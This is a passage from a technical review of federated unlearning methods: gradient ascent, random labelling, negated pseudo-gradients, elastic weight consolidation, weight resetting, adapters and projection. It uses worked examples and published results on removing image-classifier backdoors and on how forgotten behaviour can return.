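The reference model still reflects the target client's data, because leaving the client out of one average doesn't remove its influence on earlier rounds. In the MNIST tests, the reference model still had a backdoor success rate of 89.53%. Starting from this model helps preserve accuracy, but gradient ascent is needed to remove the client's influence.

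### Choosing the radius and the threshold

Suppose in the one-weight example the retained clients' last round of training moved the weight halfway from 1.4 to 1, which puts the reference model at 1.2. Without early stopping, ascent continues to the edge of the ball. A radius of 0.1 leaves the weight at 1.1, which keeps some of the target client's influence. A radius of 0.2 gives exactly 1, and a radius of 1 gives 0.2, where the retained loss is 0.32. The best radius depends on where the retrained model lies, which nobody knows without retraining.

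Halimi and colleagues set the radius $\delta$ to a third of the average distance between the reference model and ten random models, so that the result stays closer to the reference than a random model would be. This adapts the radius to the network, but not to how much the client has changed the model.

Early stopping can end the ascent before it reaches the edge. In the first version of the paper, the client holds back part of its data and stops when accuracy on that part falls below 12%. A higher threshold would preserve more accuracy but remove less of the client's influence. With ten classes, 12% is barely better than guessing. This threshold is probably too low even for a client with a backdoor. If 66% of the client's images carry the trigger, as in the later version's tests, the other 34% have correct labels. A model retrained without the client would classify nearly all of those correctly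 and match about a tenth of the false labels, so its accuracy on the client's data would be about 40%. To bring accuracy down to 12%, the ascent must also make the model misclassify ordinary images.

The later version uses a distance instead. As printed, its rule stops the ascent when the model is *closer* than $\tau$ to the target client's last local model. Ascent is meant to move away from that model, so the intended rule is presumably to stop when the model is farther than $\tau$ from it. The value of $\tau$ was chosen by trying values between 2 and 6.

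### Halimi and colleagues' results

The first version reports the following results for MNIST with ten clients. Clean accuracy means accuracy on test images without the trigger.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.78% | 92.32% |
| After ascent | 46.01% | 0% |
| After one recovery round | 94.33% | 8.68% |
| Retrained model | 97.26% | 9.91% |

Gradient ascent removes the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy by 52.77 points. One recovery round restores 48.32 of those points, even though each retained client trains on only 25 batches of 128 images. The remaining gap to the retrained model is 2.93 points. Backdoor success rises from 0% to 8.68%, but the retrained model gives the planted answer about as often, so the 0% reflected over-forgetting and the rise is not a failure.

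With five clients, clean accuracy after ascent was only 15.46%, possibly because each client holds twice as many images, so the same number of passes allows about twice as many ascent steps. Settings that leave a damaged but usable model in one federation can therefore make the model nearly useless in another.

In the later version, one recovery round with ten clients gave 96.6% clean accuracy and 12.35% backdoor success on MNIST. Retraining took more than five rounds to match these results. Halimi and colleagues also tested EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and CIFAR-10, and report performance comparable to retraining on all three datasets, with 5 to 24 times less communication.

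The savings were smaller in the tests with mirrored images, at most 5.8-fold. To reach 98.13% clean accuracy on MNIST with five clients, the method used 566 megabytes of communication and retraining used 1,039, a 1.8-fold saving. Given the size of the network, that is about 21 rounds against 39. Recovery training after ascent starts from a better model than retraining does, but the last few points of accuracy can still take many rounds.

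### Training on random labels

Another way to make a model worse on the target client's data is to give the data random labels and train normally. With $K$ equally likely labels, a model minimises its average loss by giving every class a probability of $1/K$, for a loss of $\ln K$ (about 2.3 for ten classes). Training therefore has a natural stopping point, which ascent lacks. For an ordinary client, though, uniform predictions are the wrong target. A large network may also memorise the random labels, as Jin and colleagues note, and then give confident wrong answers.

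Nguyen, Vu and colleagues tested random labels, which they call flipping, in the five-client federation described earlier. The target client trained on random labels for ten rounds, and the server included its model in the average each round. The CIFAR-100 figures come from their supplementary material.

| Stage | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 backdoor success | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 backdoor success |
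|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.5% | 98.4% | 33.1% | 94.6% |
| After one random-label round | 17.9% | 0.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| After ten | 70.3% | 12.7% | 5.5% | 82.4% |
| After one recovery round | 80.5% | 9.4% | 41.5% | 0.7% |
| After 30 recovery rounds | 80.6% | 9.3% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
| Retrained model | 79.6% | 10.1% | 42.8% | 0.9% |

The final models are close to the retrained ones, but the intermediate results are erratic. On CIFAR-100, the backdoor seems to have returned by the tenth round. However, the model's clean accuracy was 5.5% at that point, so it may have been assigning the backdoor's target label to many kinds of image. One recovery round reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.7%.

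Random labelling was also slower than ascent. It ran about four times as fast as retraining on MNIST when the client left after 50 rounds, but when the client left after ten rounds, it was slower than retraining, taking 132 seconds rather than 102.

*FedDPG* (2025) describes a variant for deleting individual examples. The client randomly relabels the examples to be forgotten and mixes them with correctly labelled ones from the rest of its data, which should limit the loss of accuracy. A client that wants all its data forgotten has no other examples to mix in.

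### Negated pseudo-gradients

In their method, PUF, Mora and colleagues avoid the runaway steps of gradient ascent by having the target client train normally and the server apply the client's update in the opposite direction. They call the update a pseudo-gradient because the server can treat it like a gradient.

1. The server sends the current model $w_t$ to the target client.
2. The client trains for one pass over its data, with its real labels, and returns the change $\Delta_u=w_u-w_t$.
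3. The server subtracts a multiple of this change:

$$w_{\text{unlearn}}=w_t-\eta_u\,\Delta_u$$

4. The retained clients carry out recovery training from the new model.

Unlike subtracting stored updates, this method requires the server to have only one fresh update and no history. In the one-weight example, local training that moves the weight halfway from 1.4 to 3 gives an update of 0.8. An $\eta_u$ of 0.5 then moves the weight from 1.4 to 1, which matches the retrained model, while an $\eta_u$ of 2 moves it to −0.2. The scaling factor $\eta_u$ therefore has the same role as $\delta$ in projected ascent. In Mora and colleagues' tests, raising $\eta_u$ improved forgetting but lengthened recovery.

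PUF can run in a special round with only the target client, or in a regular round where the retained clients train too and the server adds their updates as usual. The default scaling factor is 2 in a special round and 20 in a regular one. The two have roughly the same effect, because in a regular round with ten similar-sized clients the target client's update has a weight of only a tenth.

The tests used ordinary clients with correct labels. For CIFAR-100 with ten clients, Mora and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, removing a different client each time. They stopped recovery once test accuracy passed the retrained model's, so the methods differ in how many rounds recovery took and how much of the client's data had been forgotten by then.

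| Model | Rounds, IID | Forgetting accuracy, IID | Rounds, non-IID | Forgetting accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 79.82% | – | 62.93% |
| Retrained model | 200 | 58.01% | 200 | 33.52% |
| Projected ascent | 12.1 | 72.81% | 7.0 | 37.43% |
| PUF, special round | 4.1 | 62.84% | 7.3 | 35.04% |
| PUF, regular round | 5.2 | 62.36% | 8.0 | 33.74% |

With IID data, projected ascent moved forgetting accuracy only 32% of the way from the original model's level to the retrained model's, while PUF moved it 78% to 80% of the way. Both methods came much closer to the retrained model with non-IID data. The averages make PUF look slightly better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Its regular version averaged 0.22 points from the retrained model in the table, but the typical error for a single client was 2.37 points.

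PUF is sometimes slower than projected ascent. With a pre-trained vision transformer on non-IID CIFAR-100 data, it needed 13.8 or 17.0 recovery rounds, compared with 6.9 for projected ascent. However, its typical error in forgetting accuracy was lower, at 2.54 or 2.00 points compared with 4.35.

Mora and colleagues also tested PUF on prostate scans, where the model outlines the organ. Retraining without one data provider lowered the test score from 86.54% to 82.69%, a loss caused by the missing data. PUF took 41.8 rounds to recover to the retrained model's level. It scored 76.71% on the forgotten scans, compared with 73.29% for the retrained model.

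The experiments did not include backdoors, which could be harder for PUF to remove. If the model already fits the trigger almost perfectly, normal training on it produces almost no update to reverse. If $v$ is at 4.9 in the earlier example, where a backdoor works best at $v=5$, local training that moves it halfway to 5 gives an update of 0.05. Subtracting twice that leaves $v$ at 4.8. Gradient ascent also starts slowly from 4.9, but each step is larger than the last. With $\eta=0.25$, the distance from 5 grows from 0.1 to 8.7 in 20 steps.

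### Why forgotten behaviour can return

Recovery training uses only the retained clients' data, yet accuracy on the target client's data often rises. Pan and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The model may learn similar patterns from the retained clients' data, which would also happen in a retrained model and needs no correction. The other possible cause is reversion, in which the model moves back towards the original model and regains what it had forgotten.

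Reversion can happen because ascent often leaves the model fairly near the original, which already suited the retained clients, so going back is a short way to lower their loss. This can revive a backdoor that none of them has seen, as a small example shows. Suppose the retained clients' predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, $w+v$, which should be 2, and the backdoor works best at $v=5$. Training with the target client gives $w=-3$ and $v=5$, which suits both the retained clients and the target client. Retraining from $w=v=0$ without the target client gives $w=1$ and $v=1$.

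Now suppose unlearning lowers $v$ to 1, the retrained model's value, and leaves $w$ at −3. The sum is −2, so recovery training raises both weights equally until the sum reaches 2. This gives $w=-1$ and $v=3$, so half of the lost backdoor weight has returned. It returns because unlearning left $w$ at the value it took on to compensate for the backdoor.

*FedCARE* defines this "relearning" by the direction of the recovery update. If $w_{\text{rec}}$ is the model after recovery, relearning becomes prominent when

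$$(w_{\text{rec}}-w_{\text{unlearn}})\cdot(w_{\text{orig}}-w_{\text{unlearn}})>0$$

Movement toward the original model isn't always harmful, since correct recovery from over-forgetting also moves the one-weight model that way. Meeting the condition can be a sign of reversion, but confirming it requires comparing the model with the retrained one.

### When it returns

Pan and colleagues used ten clients to measure reversion after projected ascent. They trained the original models for 2,000 rounds, then allowed up to 100 rounds for unlearning and up to 200 for unlearning and recovery combined. The figures are backdoor success rates.

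| Data | Original | After ascent | After recovery | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes per client | 99.1% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes per client | 95.7% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 89.3% | 10.1% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 89.7% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes per client | 75.4% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 0.9% |
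| CIFAR-10, IID | 24.3% | 1.9% | 14.4% | 2.2% |

Retained accuracy recovered to about the original level in all six cases, but much of the backdoor also returned. Similar data held by other clients can't explain the backdoor's return, because the retrained models hardly respond to the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with five classes per client, the distance to the original model also shrank during recovery, as expected if the model was reverting. Models also reverted after a version of ascent that protects important weights.

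The backdoor returned less strongly with IID data, but on CIFAR-10 this is partly because it was weak to begin with. The final rate of 14.4% was still 59% of the original, compared with 80% for clients with five classes. The difference was clearer on Fashion-MNIST, where the backdoor returned to 22% of its original rate with IID data and 78% with five classes per client. With 20 clients on CIFAR-10, the rate returned to 22.0%, close to the original 22.6%.

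The timing of the request can matter too. In tests by Nguyen, Vu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, projected ascent kept the backdoor from returning when the client left after 100 rounds of training. Backdoor success was 10.0% after 30 recovery rounds, about the same as in the retrained model. When the client left after 20 rounds, the rate climbed back to almost 100% during recovery. Random labels kept the backdoor from returning in that case, but failed when the client had only two rounds to unlearn instead of ten.

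A late request doesn't always prevent reversion. Pan and colleagues saw strong reversion after 2,000 rounds of training. Their networks, data splits and recovery periods differed from those of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, and neither group varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which explains the different results. To limit reversion, *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) weakens updates during recovery to the parts of the model that matter most for the forgotten data.

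## Elastic weight consolidation and protection of important weights

Gradient ascent changes any weight that affects the target client's loss, including weights that the retained clients depend on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing those weights, so that most of the forgetting happens in weights the retained clients hardly use.

### Origin in continual learning

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* to stop a network that has learned task A from losing that ability when it then trains only on task B. They reasoned that a large network can perform A equally well with many different sets of weights, so there is probably a set close to the current one that also performs B. To find it, training on B minimises

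$$L(w)=L_B(w)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,I_i\,(w_i-w_{A,i})^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $w_{A,i}$ is the value that weight $i$ had after training on task A, and $I_i$ is that weight's importance to A. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on more important weights. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one.

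The importance values come from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p_w(y\mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y$ for example $x$. The average runs over examples from task A and over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. If a small change in a weight would alter the predictions a lot, its importance is high. If the change would make no difference, its importance is zero.

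At a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The Fisher matrix requires only first derivatives, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) recommends it because it therefore takes less computation. The two matrices are equal in some cases, such as logistic regression.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network soon forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the next one properly, while EWC preserved the old tasks and learned the new ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit tests and also found much less forgetting with EWC,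 though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

### An example with two weights

In unlearning, the old task is to serve the retained clients and the new one is to forget the target client. Let $d_i$ be the change in weight $i$, and let $g_i$ be how fast the target loss rises as that weight increases. With small changes, the forgetting gain is about $\sum_i g_i d_i$, and EWC looks for the changes that maximise

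$$\sum_i g_i d_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i I_i d_i^2$$

The best change for each weight is

$$d_i=\frac{g_i}{\lambda I_i}$$

Suppose one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1. The estimated damage to the retained clients is $\frac12\sum_i I_i d_i^2$, which omits $\lambda$ because $\lambda$ affects which changes are chosen but not the harm they do.

| Case | Change in important weight | Change in unimportant weight | Forgetting gain | Estimated damage |
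|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of 1 on both, $\lambda=1$ | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 5.05 |
| Same gain from equal changes | 5.05 | 5.05 | 10.1 | 128.8 |
| Gradient of 1 on both, $\lambda=2$ | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 | 1.26 |
| Gradient of 1 on the important weight only, $\lambda=1$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

EWC moves the unimportant weight 100 times as far as the important one, so it achieves the same forgetting as changing both weights equally, with about one twenty-fifth of the damage. Doubling $\lambda$ halves the forgetting and quarters the damage.

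In the last case, only the important weight can raise the target loss, and EWC barely moves it, which protects accuracy by preventing the forgetting. Raising the target loss by 10.1 would require changing that weight by 10.1, which would cause damage of about 510. EWC would allow this change only if $\lambda$ fell to about 0.01.

This case is more likely when the target client's data resemble the other clients' data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the Fisher matrices of pairs of tasks and found that similar tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. Very different tasks shared fewer weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. Some blocking is appropriate, since *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* argues that a model should keep what it also learns from the retained clients. But the same weights may hold traces of the target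 client's individual examples, which EWC would also protect.

The damage estimate is also less reliable for large changes, such as the change of 10 in the unimportant weight. In a logistic regression with a single input $x$, the weight's importance is $p(1-p)x^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. With $x=2$, the importance is 1 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.04 when $p$ is 99%. A confident model therefore appears to have many unimportant weights. These weights become more important as gradient ascent makes the model less confident, but EWC usually keeps using the old importance values.

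### Ascent with an EWC penalty

Wu, Guo and colleagues brought EWC into federated unlearning. In *Federated Unlearning: Guarantee the Right of Clients to Forget* (2022), they combined it with stochastic gradient ascent in a general procedure for class, client and sample requests. *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation* (2026) describes the combination as ascent on the removed client's loss, with restrictions on changing weights that are important to the remaining clients. A simple way to write such an objective is

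$$\max_w\ F_{\text{tar}}(w)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i I_i\,(w_i-w_{\text{orig},i})^2$$

In the one-weight example, the original model is at 1.4, the retrained model is at 1 and the weight's importance to the retained clients is 1. For any $\lambda$ above 1, the maximum is at

$$w=\frac{1.4\lambda-3}{\lambda-1}$$

A $\lambda$ of 5 gives exactly 1. A $\lambda$ of 2 gives −0.2, which is over-forgetting, and a $\lambda$ of 10 gives 1.22, which leaves some of the target client's influence. When $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the penalty is too weak to stop the ascent. Choosing $\lambda$ is therefore as difficult as choosing the radius in projected ascent.

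The example also shows a problem with pulling weights back to the original model. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty assumes that the old weights are at a minimum of the old task's loss. But the original model minimises the loss for all clients, including the target client, and a different model would minimise the loss for the retained clients alone. The penalty estimates that moving from 1.4 to 1 would raise the retained clients' loss by 0.08, when it would actually lower it by 0.08. EWC therefore penalises even forgetting that would help these clients.

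Pan and colleagues tested ascent with EWC in the same ten-client experiments in which they measured reversion after projected ascent.

| Data | Retained accuracy, original | After ascent with EWC | After projected ascent | Backdoor success after EWC and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes per client | 85.2% | 25.5% | 22.7% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, five classes per client | 86.9% | 23.3% | 17.8% | 40.0% |
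| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 89.8% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes per client | 58.9% | 19.9% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10, five classes per client | 65.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 59.2% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 73.1% | 25.9% | 27.1% | 14.0% |

EWC preserved at most 5.5 points more accuracy than projected ascent, and on CIFAR-10 it preserved slightly less. Recovery training brought retained accuracy back to about its original level, but much of the backdoor also returned. The backdoor's final success rate was lower with EWC than with projected ascent in four cases and higher in two.

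The average also hid large differences between clients. On CIFAR-10 with five classes per client, the original model's accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 68.3% across the retained clients. Immediately after the EWC step, accuracy was 0% for one of these clients and 88.0% for another.

Pan and colleagues blame the method's fixed settings, since nobody can know the best values in advance. A larger $\lambda$ might have preserved more accuracy, but it could also have left more of the backdoor. The form of the penalty may also contribute, because its gradient is zero at the original model and grows with distance from it. The first step is therefore the same as in gradient ascent without the penalty.

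### Overwriting with untrained teachers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented FedAF in *Class-wise Federated Unlearning*. In this method, the target client replaces what the model has learned from one class of the client's data.

1. The target client creates ten networks with random, untrained weights, which act as teachers.
2. It runs the images to be forgotten through the teachers and averages their predictions, which gives each image a new label made up of class probabilities.
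3. It multiplies the correct class's probability by a factor $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It trains the current model on the relabelled images for one pass, with a modified EWC penalty.
5. The server averages the result with the other clients' models as usual.

The method includes the third step because an untrained network can favour the correct class by chance. If the teachers give that class a probability of 20% and $\sigma$ is 0.5, its new probability is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Li and colleagues also tried uniform and random labels, but these often left considerable accuracy on the forgotten class. They treat 0% as the ideal accuracy on the target data, which is too low for ordinary images if other clients hold the same class.

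They call the relabelled images $\mathcal{M}$ and the same images with their original labels $\mathcal{R}$. The client minimises

$$L_{\mathcal{M}}-L_{\mathcal{R}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big\|\hat{J}\,(w-w_{\text{orig}})\big\|^2$$

The last term is an EWC penalty that approximates the loss on all the client's data, and $\hat{J}$ is a compressed table of gradients. The penalty also protects what the model learned from the data to be forgotten, so Li and colleagues subtract the loss on those data, $L_{\mathcal{R}}$.

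In the one-weight example, this kind of subtraction corrects for the pull back to the original model. The penalty for everyone's data is $(w-1.4)^2/2$. Subtracting the target client's share of the loss, $0.1(w-3)^2$, moves the minimum to 1, which is the retrained model's weight. But this works only if the two terms are in the right proportion. With a $\lambda$ of 10, the penalty is ten times larger while the subtracted loss stays the same, so the minimum is at 1.37. Li and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 10 in their experiments, so the penalty may still have protected some of what the model was meant to forget.

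They tested the method with four clients. The images to be forgotten carried a backdoor. Before unlearning, it succeeded 81% of the time on MNIST and 74% on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of faces). The figures below are averages of their results over all classes in each dataset. "Regularised ascent" is their version of Wu, Guo and colleagues' method.

| Dataset and measure | Retrained | FedAF | FedAF without EWC | Regularised ascent |
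|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, test accuracy | 96.6% | 92.1% | 40.0% | 69.3% |
| MNIST, backdoor success | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 81.0% | 80.4% | 28.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor success | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| CelebA, test accuracy | 88.4% | 88.1% | 30.9% | 32.7% |
| CelebA, backdoor success | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Without EWC, test accuracy falls by 52 to 57 points while backdoor success stays about the same. The version without EWC uses an ordinary training loss, which lacks both the EWC penalty and the subtracted term. But the subtracted term is a form of gradient ascent and should if anything lower accuracy, so the penalty is probably what preserves it. EWC works well with backdoored images in these tests, but it may still block the forgetting of ordinary images, which share more weights with the data to be kept.

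Li and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 50. Accuracy on the target data stayed near 0% for $\lambda$ up to 10 and rose at higher values, which suggests that a strong penalty was starting to block forgetting. Accuracy on the other data kept rising with $\lambda$, though by smaller and smaller amounts, and fell when training ran for more than one pass.

FedAF took 9.3 seconds to forget a CIFAR-10 class, compared with 891 seconds for retraining. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well in large federations. The target client's update has a weight of 25% in the average with four equal clients, but only 1% with 100.

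### Who computes the importance values

In FedAF, the target client computes the importance values from its own data, without help from other clients. This makes sense when the client wants to forget one class and keep the rest. If the client wants all of its data forgotten, though, the penalty is based only on data the model should forget, so it contains no direct information about which weights matter for the retained clients.

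For client unlearning, the retained clients can compute the importance values instead. Each client computes every weight's importance on its own data, and the server averages the results in proportion to how much data each client has. In the three-client federation introduced earlier, the first two clients count for 0.625 and 0.375 of the average after the third leaves. If a weight has an importance of 2 for the first client and 10 for the second, its overall importance is 5. The server needs only the weighted total, so the clients can encrypt their individual values. However, the clients must be available, and each must send as much data as for an ordinary update.

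Averaging a weight's importance across clients can understate how much it matters to one of them. If a weight matters to only one of 63 retained clients that count equally, its average importance is 1/63 of its importance to that client. EWC may then let the weight change a lot, even if this ruins the model for that client.

The importance calculation should exclude the target client's data. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (2021) describes earlier Fisher-based methods for pooled data, which compute the Fisher matrix on the remaining data only. In the backdoor example, the retained clients' loss doesn't depend on the extra weight $v$, so its importance on their data is zero and EWC doesn't penalize changes to it. Including the target client, which has 20% of the data, raises the importance of $v$ to 0.2, and the penalty then protects the backdoor.

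### Limits of the diagonal approximation

Standard EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats each weight as if its effect didn't depend on the others. The full matrix for a ResNet-18 would have about 125 trillion entries and take up about 500 terabytes.

The example of reversion after ascent shows that the diagonal penalty can be inaccurate because it ignores interactions between weights. The retained clients' loss there depends only on the sum of two weights and can be written as $(w+v-2)^2/2$. The original model has $w=-3$ and $v=5$, and the retrained model has $w=v=1$. Moving from one to the other leaves this loss unchanged, because the sum stays at 2. But each weight has an importance of 1, so the diagonal penalty gives an estimated damage of 16. The penalty can also underestimate damage. Raising both weights by 1 from the original model increases the loss by 2, but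 the diagonal estimate is only 1.

The diagonal penalty therefore does not change $w$ when ascent lowers $v$. In the earlier example, half of the lost backdoor weight returned during recovery because $w$ had stayed at −3. This may help explain why models reverted after ascent with EWC in Pan and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues' compressed table keeps some of the interactions between weights. To build it, the client starts with one row of gradients for each example, divides the examples into a small number of groups, reverses the signs of some rows at random and adds up the rows in each group. In the two-weight example, every row has equal entries for $w$ and $v$, and so does every sum. The penalty therefore correctly depends on the change in $w+v$.

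### Dampening the target client's contributions

Other methods change selected weights directly instead of adding a penalty. CONDA does this on the server, without help from clients. As *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* describes it, the server tracks each client's contributions to the weights during training. When a client leaves, the server estimates that client's relative influence on each weight and applies a dampening factor to the weights most strongly associated with the client.

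Contributions don't measure how important a weight is to the retained clients, and a weight that the target client changed a lot may be just as important to them. Dampening that shrinks a weight towards zero can also move it the wrong way. In the one-weight example, multiplying 1.4 by 0.71 gives roughly the retrained model's weight of 1. But if the target client's best weight were −1 instead of 3, the original model's weight would be 0.6, and shrinking it would move it farther from 1.

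### Resetting the most informative weights

Balordi and colleagues look for weights that matter more to the target data than to the data as a whole. They model an attacker who tries to work out from the weights whether the target data were in the training set, and derive a score for how much each weight reveals:

$$\text{score}_i=\left(\frac{h_i^{\text{target}}}{h_i^{\text{all}}}\right)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight $i$. All clients compute these values separately for the data to be forgotten and the data to be kept, and send them to the server. In each layer, the server resets the highest-scoring weights to their initial values until the reset weights account for a chosen percentage of the layer's total score. The retained clients then train only the reset weights, typically for one pass.

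Suppose the two weights in the earlier example have importances of 10 and 0.1 for the retained clients, and 10 and 1 for a target client with 20% of the data. Their importances across all clients are then 10 and 0.28, so their scores are 1 and about 12.8. The server resets the second weight first, even though the first is ten times as important for the target client. Like EWC, the score favours changing weights that matter little to the retained clients.

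When clients have similar data, however, a weight matters about as much to the target client's data as to everyone's. The scores are then all close to 1 and don't show which weights serve mainly the target client. This may be why removing 40% of the score in Balordi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with IID clients cut test accuracy from 79.48% to 10.00%, which is no better than guessing.

| CIFAR-10 model, IID clients | Test accuracy | Accuracy on target data |
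|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.48% | 99.95% |
| Retrained model | 77.67% | 77.57% |
| After the reset | 10.00% | 10.08% |
| After further training | 73.01% | 77.79% |

The final model probably retains some influence from the target data, although its accuracy on that data is almost the same as the retrained model's and Balordi and colleagues give it a forgetting score of 0.99 out of 1. With IID clients, accuracy on the target data should be close to test accuracy, as it is for the retrained model, but the final model is 4.78 points more accurate on the target data than on the test data. A membership attack also had 52.6% accuracy against the final model, compared with 49.91% against the retrained model.

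The method did better against a backdoor on MNIST. The reset lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.11%, and the rate was 0.31% after further training. The model then correctly classified 98.82% of the images with the trigger. In Balordi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a higher reset percentage generally brought the membership attack closer to chance but also lowered test accuracy.

The method was slower than retraining in all the tests. Balordi and colleagues estimate that it would match the speed of retraining on CIFAR-10 only if the original training took 113 passes over the data. They used 40, so unlearning took nearly three times as long as retraining. Their table gives 0.34 as the ratio of unlearning time to retraining time, but this appears to be the inverse.

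### Sparse adapters

*Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting* (2025) describes FUSED, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The server compares the models that clients return with the model it sent out to identify the layers most sensitive to what clients learn. For each of these layers, it creates a sparse adapter, a matrix with only a small, randomly chosen share of its entries kept. The retained clients train the adapters on their data, and the server combines the result with the original layers. The server and clients exchange only the adapters, which reduces communication.

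EWC and FUSED can therefore treat the same layers in opposite ways. EWC limits changes to weights that strongly affect the retained clients' predictions, while FUSED concentrates its changes in the layers that respond most to training and relies on new training to overwrite the target client's influence there. As with continued training, though, the retained clients' data do not directly train the adapters to counteract a backdoor.

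Removing the adapters restores the original model, which is useful if a client changes its mind or the server made a mistake. But anyone with the original weights still has a model influenced by the target client's data. If the client has a legal right to erasure, the operator may therefore have to merge the adapters permanently and delete the original weights, which makes the unlearning irreversible.

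## Updates that avoid conflict with retained clients

Before forgetting starts, EWC estimates which weights the retained clients need. In other methods, the retained clients compute new information about the current model, often in every round. The server uses this information to remove the parts of the forgetting step that would raise those clients' loss.

### Orthogonal projection

Orthogonal projection removes the part of the unlearning gradient $g_u$ that lies along the retained gradient $g_r$:

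$$g_u'=g_u-\frac{g_u\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The remaining part is at right angles to $g_r$, so a very small step against it leaves the retained loss unchanged.

Suppose the retained gradient is (1, 0). Projection turns an unlearning gradient of (−3, 4) into (0, 4), which keeps 80% of its length. An unlearning gradient of (−4.9, 1) is about as long but conflicts more strongly, so it becomes (0, 1) and keeps only 20%. For the same small step size, the fall in the unlearning loss is proportional to the square of the remaining length, so the first projected step achieves 64% of the original progress in forgetting and the second only 4%.

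Taking larger steps to compensate weakens the protection. If a step changes the weights by $d$, the retained loss changes by approximately

$$g_r\cdot d+\frac12\,d^{\top}H\,d$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the retained loss. Projection makes the first term zero but does nothing about the second, which grows with the square of the step. For example, the retained loss $(w^2+v^2)/2$ has a gradient of (1, 0) at $w=1$, $v=0$. Lowering $v$ by 0.1 is an orthogonal step and raises the loss by only 0.005, but lowering it by 1 raises the loss by 0.5. The gradient at the new point is (1, −1), so lowering $v$ further now conflicts with the retained loss directly. The server therefore needs new gradients after each step.

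Strict projection can also block forgetting that would help the retained clients. In the one-weight example, both gradients at the original model point towards lowering the weight from 1.4 to 1. But a single weight leaves no direction orthogonal to the retained gradient, so the model would stay at 1.4. A real network has millions of weights and therefore many orthogonal directions, but projection still removes any part of the forgetting step that would also help the retained clients.

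With several retained clients, the server can project the update against each client's gradient separately, which protects each client better than projecting against the average gradient. For example, if two clients have gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). A step along the second weight then leaves the average loss unchanged but raises one client's loss and lowers the other's.

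### Subspace unlearning

In *Subspace based Federated Unlearning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced SFU, which projects the weight update to be orthogonal to the retained clients' data instead of their gradients. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so changing the weights by $\Delta W$ changes the output by $\Delta W x$, which is zero if the change is orthogonal to the input.

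1. The target client performs gradient ascent on its own data and sends the resulting update to the server.
2. Each retained client runs a sample of its data through the model and sends the server the inputs that reach each layer, multiplied by a random factor.
3. The server uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in these inputs.
4. It removes those directions from the target client's update and applies the rest to the model.

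If one layer's retained inputs all lie along (1, 0) and the target client's are (1, 1), an ascent update of (2, 3) becomes (0, 3). The retained outputs don't change, and the target client's output changes by 3 instead of 5. If every layer's update were orthogonal to every retained input, the retained outputs would stay the same at any step size. SFU only approximates this, because it samples the data and keeps just the main directions.

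If the target client's inputs also lie along (1, 0), the permitted update has no effect on them either. SFU should therefore work better on a backdoor, whose trigger creates unusual inputs, than on an ordinary client's data. Li and colleagues tested SFU on a backdoor, using ten IID clients, and ran ten rounds of recovery after the forgetting step.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy, original | After SFU | After recovery | Backdoor success after recovery | Backdoor success, retrained |
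|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 99.31% | 99.29% | 99.37% | 12.63% | 11.55% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 72.83% | 57.75% | 72.87% | 2.18% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.12% | 44.60% | 76.84% | 3.12% | 7.23% |
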